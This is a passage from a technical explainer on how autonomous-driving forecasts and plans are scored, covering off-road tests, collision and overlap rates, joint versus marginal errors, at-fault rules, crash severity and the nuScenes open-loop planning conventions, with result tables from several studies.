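3. Measure the distance between the two endpoints along connected lanes, moving only forwards or backwards and never sideways.
4. Count a hit if this distance is below 0.7 metres plus 0.2 seconds times the vehicle's average true speed.

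For the car in the example, which drives at 10 metres per second, the limit is 2.7 metres. A forecast that ends 1.9 metres to the left, in the oncoming lane, is a hit under the usual 2-metre circle but a miss under LMR. The reverse is true of a forecast that ends 2.5 metres too far along the correct lane. Forecast B is a hit under both if it ends in the correct lane. Both ignore the rest of the path, so LMR can't replace an off-road test.

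Schmidt and colleagues tested three models on vehicles in the Argoverse 2 validation data:

| Model | Miss rate, K = 1 | LMR, K = 1 | Miss rate, K = 6 | LMR, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred | 75.7% | 74.3% | 42.6% | 44.3% |
| HiVT | 71.8% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| LaneGCN | 71.1% | 68.6% | 25.9% | 29.7% |

The order of the models is the same in every column, although the relative gap between HiVT and LaneGCN at K = 6 shrinks from 16% to 12%. Surprisingly, CRAT-Pred, the only one of the three that doesn't use a map, has the smallest increase at K = 6. Each difference is a net figure because some hits become misses and vice versa, so a small difference doesn't mean that few forecasts changed. Three models are also too few to show whether LMR would reorder a close leaderboard.

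LMR doesn't measure sideways distance, so it treats a neighbouring lane in the same direction like an oncoming one. If a forecast predicts a harmless lane change that doesn't happen, LMR counts it as a miss.

For a car driving in simulation, *V-Max* adds separate "wrong-way" and "off-route" flags to the off-road test. The wrong-way flag marks a car more than 3.5 metres from every path it could legally follow. The off-route flag applies a similar test, but only to the paths that contain the human driver's route. If the human went straight at an intersection and the simulated car turns right, the car is off-route but not going the wrong way.

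A low off-road rate is impressive only if the model also makes progress, because a car that starts on the road and never moves passes all these tests.

### Training a model to stay on the road

Developers can add the map test to a model's training. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) is an early example. It builds on CoverNet, a network that chooses from a fixed set of trajectories and normally learns only which one is closest to the recorded path. CoverNet's usual training penalises a wrong choice equally whether it nearly matches that path or leaves the road.

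To apply the added penalty, a program first checks whether each trajectory in the set stays entirely inside the drivable area. A second loss then trains the network to give higher scores to trajectories that stay on the road and lower scores to those that leave it. A weight sets the importance of this loss relative to the original one.

The penalty improved DAC at every amount of training data tested. The relative gains were larger for the less likely trajectories, which minADE and minFDE are least likely to score. Since the penalty doesn't require recorded future trajectories, the network could also train on maps alone before training on traffic data, which helped most when recordings were scarce.

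Newer systems penalise the car's outline and respond to the distance from the edge as well as to the violation itself. *SV-WAM* (2026) describes a driving system with a loss based on a signed distance:

Φ(u) = distance from u to the nearest non-drivable point − distance from u to the nearest drivable point

Φ is positive on the road and negative off it. In the example, it is 3.5 metres at the car's starting line if the kerb is the nearest edge, and −1.5 metres at the right side of the car in forecast B after 2 seconds. The loss samples Φ across the car's outline and begins to rise before the car reaches the edge, so training pushes forecasts away from the kerb even when they have not crossed it.

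The drivable area test in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving plans, inspired this loss. When a model trains on almost the same test that later scores it, a high drivable area compliance (DAC) score shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that the model also chooses the correct lane or yields to other traffic.

### When the human driver is off the road too

An exact replay of a recorded human drive can count as off-road. In *Waymax*, such replays register as off-road in 0.32% of episodes and as collisions in 0.61%. The simulator flags an episode if the event occurs at any time step. With about 44,000 scenarios in the evaluation set, that is roughly 140 off-road drives and 270 collisions. Zero is still a natural target for the off-road rate, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explicitly assumes that human off-road and collision rates are close to zero.

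*Waymax* attributes these events to noise in the recorded data and in the boxes that represent the vehicles. The way the simulator moves the car also affects the rates. Converting the human drives into a limited list of steering and acceleration commands changed the average position by only 9 centimetres, but raised the off-road rate to 0.41% and the collision rate to 0.67%.

The imitation model's off-road rate of 1.11% is about three and a half times the rate of the exact human replay. If the same faulty scenes cause violations in both, almost 30% of the model's violations are due to those scenes rather than to the model.

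*Waymax* calls the human rates a lower bound, but a model can go below them by taking a path that avoids the faulty spots. Sisask and colleagues, who still used the 0.32% and 0.61% figures in 2026, list an aggregate score of 99.16% for Gigaflow, a driving model that learned by driving among copies of itself. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07%. When scores are this high, a small lead may depend as much on errors in the data as on driving.

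Some human violations are real driving behavior rather than data errors. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* mentions drivers who move onto a cycle lane to pass a stopped truck, or touch one where their own lane narrows. Its map also doesn't always cover the full width of the paved road. For these reasons, the paper states that 100% compliance is not the target.

NAVSIM's second version handles such cases by dropping a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation in that scene (*CLOVER*, 2026). This keeps map errors and reasonable detours from lowering a model's score. But the rule doesn't account for how serious each violation was, so a plan that spends several seconds on the pavement gets no off-road penalty if the human driver briefly clipped a kerb.

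*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) instead uses the human driver's violations to find and correct errors in the data. Its test is based on one ordinary drive without incidents, so any violation points to a possible mistake in the car's recorded position, the tracks of other road users or the map.

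## How are collisions and overlaps counted?

A forecast can stay on the road and still pass straight through another car. The off-road rate and the distance metrics both miss this, so benchmarks also check forecasts against the positions of other road users. In its motion prediction challenge, Waymo computes the overlap rate as follows:

1. For each agent, keep only the trajectory with the highest confidence.
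2. At every time step up to the horizon, compare the agent's outline with the outlines of all objects that were visible when the forecast began.
3. If the agent overlaps anything at any step, count one overlap. Further overlaps by the same agent add nothing.
4. Divide the number of overlaps by the number of predicted agents.

In the earlier example, forecast C, the left turn, had a confidence of 0.7. If a van is parked in the side street at (22, 14), C hits it after 3 seconds and the car counts as one overlap, although the real car drove straight on. If A and C swapped confidences, the overlap would disappear even though the trajectories stayed the same.

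The visibility condition in step 2 makes the test more lenient. If a cyclist comes out from behind a lorry two seconds into the forecast, an overlap with the cyclist doesn't count, because the cyclist wasn't visible when the forecast began.

Waymo's description doesn't specify where the other objects are during the comparison. They presumably follow their recorded paths, because only the challenge for interacting pairs also compares predicted trajectories with each other.

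### Outlines and distances

A simpler test than comparing outlines counts a collision when the centres of two agents come closer than a fixed limit. This works reasonably well for pedestrians but badly for cars. Suppose all cars are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have their centres 3.5 metres apart and don't touch. If one car has driven half a metre into the back of another, their centres are 4 metres apart. Any limit large enough to detect the rear-end collision also counts the side-by-side cars as colliding.

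The time between samples also affects the count. Waymo's entrants submit one position every half second, and a car at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time. Suppose two such cars cross at right angles and reach the crossing point 0.3 seconds apart. Their outlines overlap for only 0.35 seconds. If the check uses only the submitted positions, there is a 30% chance that the whole overlap falls between two samples and the check misses the collision.

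Small errors matter most when road users are close together. If two cars pass with a gap of half a metre, a forecast that is 0.6 metres off may show a collision or a wider gap, depending on the direction of the error, yet the displacement error is the same. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* to call for metrics that account for the risk a forecast implies.

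### Which of the K trajectories counts?

Waymo's rule counts only the trajectory with the highest confidence for each agent. If one of an agent's six trajectories hits something, the collision rate under this rule is 100% when that trajectory has the highest confidence and zero otherwise. Averaging over all six gives a rate of one in six, counting a collision if any trajectory hits something gives 100%, and scoring only the safest trajectory gives zero.

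Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *RealDrive*, report both the minimum and the average over six trajectories. Their planner looks up human drives from similar situations and adapts them to the current one. They also tested the same network with randomly chosen drives, which gave it misleading examples. On 4-second plans from the Waymo data, the results were:

| Planner | minADE | Collisions per 1,000 clips, minimum | Collisions per 1,000 clips, average |
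|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner without examples | 0.164 m | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| RealDrive, similar examples | 0.152 m | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| RealDrive, random examples | 0.473 m | 1.5 | 40.1 |

With random examples, the average collision rate is 15 times as high, but the minimum hardly changes because at least one of the six plans is nearly always safe and the minimum counts only the safest one. The choice between average and minimum also affects the reported improvement. RealDrive has 40% fewer collisions than the ordinary planner by the average and 25% fewer by the minimum. Ding and colleagues give the 40% figure in their abstract.

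Using the minimum assumes that a car can always identify the safe plan among the six. The test finds that plan by using where everyone went, which a car doesn't know when it chooses. The average describes a car that picks a plan at random, so it is probably too pessimistic for a planner with sensible confidences. Waymo's rule is the closest match for a car that follows its most confident plan.

*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also averages over six candidate plans, but its plans run for 6.4 seconds. Collision rates, like off-road rates, rise with the horizon, so its rates aren't comparable with RealDrive's even though the formula is similar.

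### Two forecasts that can't both come true

Suppose two cars approach a crossing where each can either go or yield. In the recording, the first car goes and the second yields. A model predicts two scenes. In one, both cars go and crash. In the other, both yield and wait for each other.

In this example, the first car goes and the second yields, but one predicted scene has both cars going and the other has both yielding. Marginal scoring takes "go" for the first car from one scene and "yield" for the second car from the other, so the error is zero although neither scene is what happened. Joint scoring uses one scene for both cars. If going and yielding are 10 metres apart on average, either scene has one car right and the other 10 metres off, so the joint error, averaged over the two cars, is 5 metres.

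For M agents, where ADE(j, k) is the average error of agent j in predicted scene k, the two versions are:

marginal minADE = average over j of [min over k of ADE(j, k)]

joint minADE = min over k of [average over j of ADE(j, k)]

Joint minFDE is calculated the same way, using final errors. The joint value can't be lower than the marginal one, because marginal scoring allows the same scene to be used for every agent but doesn't require it.

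Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, which covers pairs of agents, uses these joint definitions and adapts the overlap rate to match. It takes the scene with the highest confidence and counts one overlap if either agent touches a visible object or the other predicted agent, then divides the total by the number of scenes instead of the number of agents.

Suppose the model's most confident forecast is that both cars will go through the crossing. Under the joint rule, the two forecasts overlap in the one scene, so the rate is 100%. The marginal rule compares each car's forecast with the other car's recorded trajectory. The first car's forecast is clear because the second car yielded in the recording, but the second car's forecast overlaps the first car's recorded trajectory, so the rate is 50%. If the most confident forecast is that both cars will yield, neither rule counts an overlap,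 even though the cars would wait at the crossing indefinitely.

As with the off-road rate, counting by scene gives higher figures when scenes contain more agents. If each of eight agents has an independent 2% chance of an overlap, the rate per scene is 15%.

### What joint scoring changed for pedestrians

Joint metrics came from vehicle research, and few pedestrian studies reported them. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, therefore rescored well-known pedestrian models on the ETH/UCY recordings, with 20 predicted scenes and a horizon of 4.8 seconds. They call the joint versions of the errors JADE and JFDE. They also retrained two of the models, AgentFormer and View Vertically, after adding a term to the loss that rewards one accurate scene for everybody. Some of the results, averaged over the five locations, were:

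| Model | Marginal minADE | Joint minADE | Mean collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.528 m | 0.589 m | 7.1% |
| MemoNet | 0.219 m | 0.428 m | 9.2% |
| View Vertically | 0.267 m | 0.408 m | 7.7% |
| View Vertically, joint loss | 0.292 m | 0.392 m | 8.8% |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m | 0.384 m | 6.3% |
| AgentFormer, joint loss | 0.245 m | 0.357 m | 5.4% |

The collision rate here is the share of people who collide with at least one other person, averaged over all 20 scenes. In the recordings, the rate is 0.5%.

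The gap between joint and marginal error varies widely across the nine models Weng and colleagues compared, though they summarise joint errors as about twice the marginal ones. MemoNet's joint error is about twice its marginal error, while Social GAN's is only 12% higher. MemoNet has the lowest marginal error of the nine but only the fifth-lowest joint error.

The gap also depends on how crowded a location is. For AgentFormer, the joint error is 7% higher than the marginal error at the quietest location, which averages 1.4 people per clip, and 145% higher at the busiest, which averages 25.7. Probability alone explains some of this. Suppose each person turns left or right with equal probability, independently of the others, and a model knows these probabilities. If it predicts 20 scenes, at least one will almost certainly be right for any given person. The chance that at least one is right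 for everyone at once is 47% with five people and less than one in a million with 25. A high joint error in a crowd therefore doesn't prove that a model misunderstands how people interact.

Retraining AgentFormer for joint accuracy lowered its joint minADE by 7% and its joint minFDE by 10%, but worsened its marginal minADE by 5%. Weng and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, partly because the mean collision rate also fell. They conclude that training a model for joint accuracy also trains it to avoid collisions.

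Their other results support this less well. The same change to View Vertically improved its joint error but raised its collision rate from 7.7% to 8.8%. Social GAN, the least accurate model on both errors, has the third-lowest collision rate of the nine. The paper also gives a second collision rate, intended for the most accurate of the 20 scenes. After retraining, AgentFormer's first rate fell, but its second rose from 14.8% to 15.9%. The paper labels the two rates inconsistently, and a rate this high for the best scene would contradict Weng and colleagues, who expect the best scene to have fewer collisions than the average one.

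Two people count as colliding if the points that represent them come within 20 centimetres of each other, although real shoulders would touch well before that. The test compares the whole stretch that each person walks between two time steps, 0.4 seconds apart, so it doesn't miss crossings between samples. However, it can also report a collision between two people who pass the same spot a moment apart.

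A collision rate also can't detect every impossible scene. Weng and colleagues show that marginal training can make a model predict that two people walking together will drift apart. Nobody collides, so only the joint distance error reveals the mistake.

### Should a forecast ever contain a collision?

A collision is always bad in a plan, but it may be correct in a forecast of other people's movements. If a driver is about to run a red light into crossing traffic, an accurate forecast includes the crash, and a forecast in which everyone brakes in time gives the planner wrong information.

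Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training data encourages this kind of optimism. They say the creators of the Waymo and Argoverse datasets deliberately left out collisions and near-collisions, so models learn to treat other drivers as "friendlier" than they sometimes are. To obtain dangerous cases, they recorded how people driving in a simulator reacted to sudden hazards. MTR, a leading model on the Waymo data, had a minADE of 0.52 metres and a miss rate of 12% there. When it was retrained and tested on the simulator data, its minADE was 1.94 metres and its miss rate was 36%. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but emergency manoeuvres involve stronger braking and sharper turns, which are harder to predict.

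A model could therefore achieve a low overlap rate on ordinary recordings by treating collisions as impossible. The rate is a better measure of consistency between forecasts than of a model's ability to anticipate danger.

### False and missed collisions under log replay

Log replay can create collisions that wouldn't happen in traffic, because the other road users never react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are 10 metres apart, both travelling at 10 metres per second. The human driver in the recording kept going, but the planner brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a pedestrian near the kerb. The replayed car doesn't slow down and hits the ego vehicle 2.6 seconds later, though a real driver would have had that time to react.

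Replay can also hide dangerous driving. Suppose the human driver signalled and edged out of a side street until an approaching car slowed and left a gap. A planner that pulls out quickly without warning still gets the gap because the other car's braking was recorded, though the real driver might not have braked for that manoeuvre. A planner can also pass within centimetres of a replayed car without penalty, although a real driver might have swerved.

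Yao notes that in real traffic the ego vehicle's plan changes what other road users are likely to do. Both errors therefore also affect open-loop plans, including those in the nuScenes planning tables, whenever a benchmark checks a plan against their recorded positions.

### At-fault collisions

One remedy is to count only the collisions that the ego vehicle caused. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count a collision as at-fault if it meets two conditions:

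- The other vehicle is in front of the ego vehicle at the moment of impact.
- The ego vehicle is moving towards it.

The rule is part of a longer rule in the NAVSIM benchmark. It excludes the rear-end collision in the braking example because the other car is behind.

Cornelisse and colleagues train a driving model by self-play, in which copies of the model drive among each other. Some versions also learn to stay close to a small sample of human driving. The researchers tested them in 10,000 Waymo scenarios of 9 seconds, with all other road users on log replay, and compared them with SMART, a model that learned mainly by imitating human drivers:

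| Model | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human driving | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes of human driving | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| SMART, 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Ten minutes of human driving data made collisions more frequent overall but at-fault collisions less frequent, so the order of the first two models depends on which collisions are counted. The models with human data also drive more patiently, yielding at intersections, keeping larger gaps and taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scenario, compared with 3.8 seconds for the model without human data. In log replay, this gives other cars more chances to hit the patient car from behind, which probably explains much of the difference.

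When copies of the model controlled all the vehicles, the 30-minute version collided in only 0.2% of cases. That figure avoids the replay problem but is optimistic in a different way, because all the other vehicles drive as the model does.

The at-fault rule can assign blame wrongly. If the ego vehicle pulls out slowly just in front of a fast car and that car hits it from behind, the ego vehicle does not count as at fault. If a replayed car cuts sharply into the ego vehicle's lane and the ego vehicle hits it, the ego vehicle counts as at fault because the other car was in front at impact, even though the ego vehicle may have had no time to avoid the crash. Cornelisse and colleagues point out such cases in a separate test of the 200 scenarios in which the recorded ego path crossed those of other road users most often. In that test, the at-fault rate of their models rose from about 0.7% to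 between 2.1% and 2.8%.

### How hard was the impact?

A collision rate gives a touch at parking speed the same weight as a crash at full speed. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also estimate severity by the change in the ego vehicle's velocity at impact, written Δv, which is a strong predictor of injury in crashes between vehicles:

Δv = 1.1 × closing speed × m(other) / (m(ego) + m(other))

The closing speed is how fast the two approach each other along the line between their centres. The mass, m, is estimated by the researchers from a vehicle's size. The factor of 1.1 allows for a slight rebound. In the braking example, the closing speed is 7.7 metres per second, so Δv is 4.3 metres per second for two equally heavy cars.

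The at-fault collisions of the self-play model without human data had a mean Δv of 2.10 metres per second and a maximum of 14.80, compared with a mean of 1.78 and a maximum of 7.36 with human data. The difference was larger among severe crashes. Δv exceeded 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23.3% of the collisions without human data and 2.0% of those with it.

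The figures for the first model are slightly inconsistent. The published shares of collisions above 1, 5 and 15 miles per hour imply a mean of at least 2.5 metres per second, which is higher than the published mean, so the mean and the shares probably come from different sets of collisions. The 2.0% also corresponds to about one crash. The human data clearly reduced the number of severe crashes, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

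The ego vehicle's Δv is also a poor measure of harm to people outside the car. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a Δv of 0.5 metres per second for the car and 10.5 for the pedestrian. Averaging the ego vehicle's Δv over all collisions would treat this crash as less severe than a gentle bump between two cars, so crashes with pedestrians and cyclists need a separate count.

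### From a rate to a distance

A collision rate of 1% may sound low. Converting it to a distance gives a better sense of scale:

distance per collision = speed × length of window / collision rate

A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 80 metres in an 8-second window, so if 1% of windows contain a collision, it has one collision every 8 kilometres on average. At the same speed, an at-fault collision rate of 0.6% in 9-second scenarios means one at-fault collision every 15 kilometres.

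The calculation assumes that the windows don't overlap and that they represent ordinary driving. If a new window started every second, a single crash would fall into about eight of them.

Crash rates from a real fleet are on a very different scale. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, or one every 2.4 million kilometres, against an estimated 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, the rate was 0.29 per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers.

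The company calculated these figures itself from crash reports that US regulators require. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is higher in this study than in the company's own figures, probably because the study defines a crash more broadly.

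A model with one collision every 8 kilometres has 300,000 times the fleet's rate, but this ratio doesn't measure relative danger because the two figures count different events. The benchmark figure counts any overlap between two rectangles, including the slightest touch and some overlaps caused by errors in the recorded positions. The fleet figure counts crashes that reportedly injured someone. Even among the crashes that Waymo had to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed the velocity of every vehicle involved by less than 1 mile per hour.

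The driving also differs. Dataset creators choose difficult scenes, whereas a taxi spends much of its time on uneventful roads. In an open-loop test, the model can't correct its 8-second plan, while a real car revises its plan continually and the drivers around it react. If the model forecasts the motion of other road users, its overlaps don't represent crashes by any car.

Some of these differences make the benchmark too harsh, but others make it too lenient. Each window starts from a position that a human driver reached safely, so a model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

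We can learn little from a benchmark about a car that is already safe. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, an 80-metre window has about a one in 30 million chance of containing one. The Waymo validation set has about 44,000 scenes and would almost certainly contain none.

Fleet crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo compares its crashed-vehicle rate with a crashed-vehicle benchmark, because comparing it with the 1.9 crashes per million miles would make its fleet look almost twice as bad. Comparing a collision rate per agent with one per scene causes the same kind of error.

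Crashes per mile are less misleading than miles per crash for comparing two systems, though distances are easier to picture. Waymo gives the example of one car that travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another that travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

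## How are these metrics applied to the car's own plan?

Unlike a forecast of what another road user will do, a plan can differ from the recording and still be good, because the human driver's path was only one acceptable way to drive. Distance errors also don't measure the direction of a deviation, so a plan that passes too close to a cyclist can have the same ADE as one that leaves extra room.

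The ego vehicle can drive only one path, so the obvious score for a planner is the error of the path it would drive, which corresponds to K = 1.

### Why planners still get six attempts

Papers on planning nevertheless often report minADE over six plans. One reason, which also applies to forecasts, is that a model without a route to follow may not know where the human driver wanted to go. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*. Reporting minADE also keeps their results comparable with earlier work.

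Their agent, AD-Memo, writes short notes about important road users and reads them again at later steps. This helps it remember, for instance, which car reached a junction first. At each moment it generates six plans for the next 6.4 seconds, and Yan and colleagues compare them with the human driver's path using minADE and two other scores:

- Average ADE is the mean error of all six plans.
- Most likely ADE is the error of the plan that the model considered most probable. It describes how the agent would do if it controlled the car.

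The general driving test covers about 145,000 moments from 9,112 clips. One of the models tested is Alpamayo 2 Super, a much larger driving model from Nvidia, which doesn't output the probabilities needed to compute most likely ADE.

| Model | minADE | Average ADE | Most likely ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.95 m | 2.08 m | – |
| AD-Memo before reinforcement learning | 1.01 m | 2.01 m | 2.05 m |
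| AD-Memo after reinforcement learning | 1.09 m | 1.86 m | 1.87 m |

Average ADE ranks the three models in the reverse order from minADE. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model by giving a reward for each plan it generates, made AD-Memo 9% worse by minADE and 9% better by most likely ADE. The reward is −0.2 times the plan's ADE, with a floor of −1. The training rewards each plan separately, so it lowers the average error and gives no extra reward for one excellent plan among five poor ones.

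According to Yan and colleagues, reinforcement learning concentrates the plans on fewer possibilities, so all six may turn left when the driver turned right. In a separate test at all-way stops, where they consider the driver's intention clear, the minADE improved from 1.05 to 0.95 metres, the average ADE from 2.12 to 1.87 and the most likely ADE from 2.26 to 1.92.

AD-Memo's most likely plan was slightly worse than its average plan in both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. A car that followed it would therefore do no better than one that picked among the six plans at random. The minADE of about 1 metre counts only the best of the six, which the model's probabilities don't help it identify.

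*DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the Chinese company Meituan that generates six candidate paths on the vehicle and passes them to a rule-based selector. The selector rejects candidates that fail its safety checks and ranks the rest by safety, efficiency and comfort. In tests on recordings, however, the system generated 2,398 candidates per scene, and its reported minADE of 1.34 metres over 8 seconds is the error of the best candidate before any selection. That figure is useful for improving the generator, because the selector can only choose a good path if the generator has produced one, but we can't tell from it which path the vehicle would have taken.

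### One plan, two averages

The best-known open-loop planning test uses the nuScenes recordings. Each system submits only one plan, so there is no best of K. The plan has six positions, one for every half second of the next 3 seconds. Papers usually report a collision rate and an "L2 error", the straight-line distance between the planned position and the human driver's. They give both at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, followed by an average.

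Two conventions for these columns are in use, named after UniAD and ST-P3, two systems that plan from camera images. If e(t) is the distance error at time t, the average under the UniAD convention is

(e(1) + e(2) + e(3)) / 3

The ST-P3 convention first averages all the errors up to each time, as Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. If A(t) is the mean of all errors from 0.5 seconds up to time t, the final average is

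(A(1) + A(2) + A(3)) / 3

Suppose a plan's errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres at the six half-second steps. The results are:

| Convention | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 0.60 m | 0.40 m |
| ST-P3 | 0.15 m | 0.25 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m |

The ST-P3 convention counts early errors repeatedly. The positions at 0.5 and 1 second enter all three averages, while those at 2.5 and 3 seconds enter only the last. As a result, the two positions in the first second carry 61% of the weight in the final score, and the two in the third second carry only 11%. The score therefore mainly measures error in the first second, when a moving car's possible positions differ little. Under the UniAD convention, the position at 3 seconds alone carries a third of the weight.

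Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Driver*, list results under both conventions. Their planner is a version of the language model GPT-3.5 that they trained to write out the coordinates of a path as text. Its scores were:

| Convention | L2 at 1, 2 and 3 s | Average L2 | Collisions at 1, 2 and 3 s | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.27, 0.74, 1.52 m | 0.84 m | 0.07, 0.15, 1.10% | 0.44% |
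| ST-P3 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 m | 0.44 m | 0.04, 0.12, 0.36% | 0.17% |

Solving for the missing half-second steps gives errors of 0.13, 0.27, 0.46, 0.74, 1.08 and 1.52 metres. These rise smoothly, as expected if both sets of distances come from the same plans. The choice of convention changes the average distance by a factor of 1.9 and the average collision rate by a factor of 2.6.

Mixing the conventions can reverse a result. Under its own convention, UniAD has an average distance error of 1.03 metres and a collision rate of 0.31%. Under the same convention, GPT-Driver's distance error is 18% lower but its collision rate is 42% higher. If GPT-Driver's figures under the ST-P3 convention were mistakenly compared with those UniAD figures, its distance error would appear 57% lower and its collision rate 45% lower.

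The nuScenes collision rate can also count collisions that didn't happen. The usual code draws the other road users on a grid and checks whether the ego vehicle's box covers an occupied cell. With 0.5-metre cells, an object can appear larger than it is. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2% of the human drivers' paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. With 0.6-metre cells, the share in the validation data rose to 3%.

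Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore used 0.1-metre cells and scored every system with the same code. For VAD, another camera-based planner, their distance errors matched those in Mao and colleagues' table to the centimetre, but they reported an average collision rate of 0.33% instead of 0.14%. The plans were presumably the same, so the difference must come from how the code counts collisions.

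### A planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues also tested how well a planner could score on nuScenes without images, a map or any information about other road users. They trained a small neural network on 21 numbers that represent the ego vehicle's last four positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right.

The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, both under the ST-P3 convention. Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test cases. Their table also gives UniAD's error as 1.03 metres, but that value follows the other convention, so the network's lead over UniAD looks larger than it was.

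Adding the inputs one at a time shows where the accuracy comes from:

| Inputs | Average L2 |
|---|---|
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 m |
| + acceleration | 0.49 m |
| + velocity | 0.35 m |
| + command | 0.29 m |

The command contains information about the recorded trajectory that the plan is scored against. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than 2 metres to that side during the next 3 seconds. In a real car, the command would come from the navigation system, which has the route but no information about whether the turn will begin within 3 seconds.

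Li and colleagues objected to the past positions for a similar reason, since a human driver had produced them and the competing systems didn't use them. They built a version without these positions, called Ego-MLP, and compared it with UniAD and VAD, which they also ran without data on the ego vehicle's motion. The last column gives the rate at which plans hit the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues introduced.

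| Planner | Cameras | Ego motion | Average L2 | Collisions | Road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

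Ego-MLP does about as well as the two complete systems on distance error and collisions. Without ego motion as an input, the camera-based systems do far worse than Ego-MLP on both measures. Even driving straight at the current speed gives a smaller distance error than either of them.

The main reason is that most of the driving in the data is simple. Li and colleagues calculate that 73.9% of the nuScenes recordings show the car driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. Zhai and colleagues found that nearly 70% of heading changes in the training data were below 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The short horizon adds to the effect. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to brake at 1 metre per second squared, a constant-speed plan is only half a metre off after 1 second and 4.5 metres off after 3. A network given the car's acceleration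 can correct most of that error without any information about why the driver braked. The ST-P3 convention also gives the first second most of the weight in the score.

The complete systems appear to use the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planning scores hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became wildly unrealistic.

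Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, tried to weaken this dependence. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, makes one plan mainly from the scene and another mainly from the car's own motion, then combines them. They tested it and VAD with false speeds:

| Speed given to the planner | VAD, average L2 | AdaptiveAD, average L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
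| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

AdaptiveAD is more accurate than VAD throughout, but for the more realistic faults its relative error depends on a correct speed almost as much as VAD's does. At half speed and zero speed, the errors of both planners grow by nearly the same factors, about five and nine respectively. Tang and colleagues describe AdaptiveAD as much more resilient, but the improvement is clear only at 100 metres per second, an unrealistic speed for a car on these roads.

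Zhai and colleagues call their own network an "impractical toy", and these results don't show that a car could drive without looking. Open-loop tests can sometimes reveal the problem. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares five planners on recordings with more varied driving, and this network had the largest distance error of the five. It also did very badly when it had to drive in simulation.

### Checking the edge of the road

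Li and colleagues introduced the curb collision rate after noticing that plans could run off the road with little effect on the two usual scores. The code draws the road boundaries on a grid of 0.1-metre cells and checks whether the plan touches them. The measure is similar to the off-road rate, but it tests whether the plan touches a line rather than whether it leaves the drivable area.

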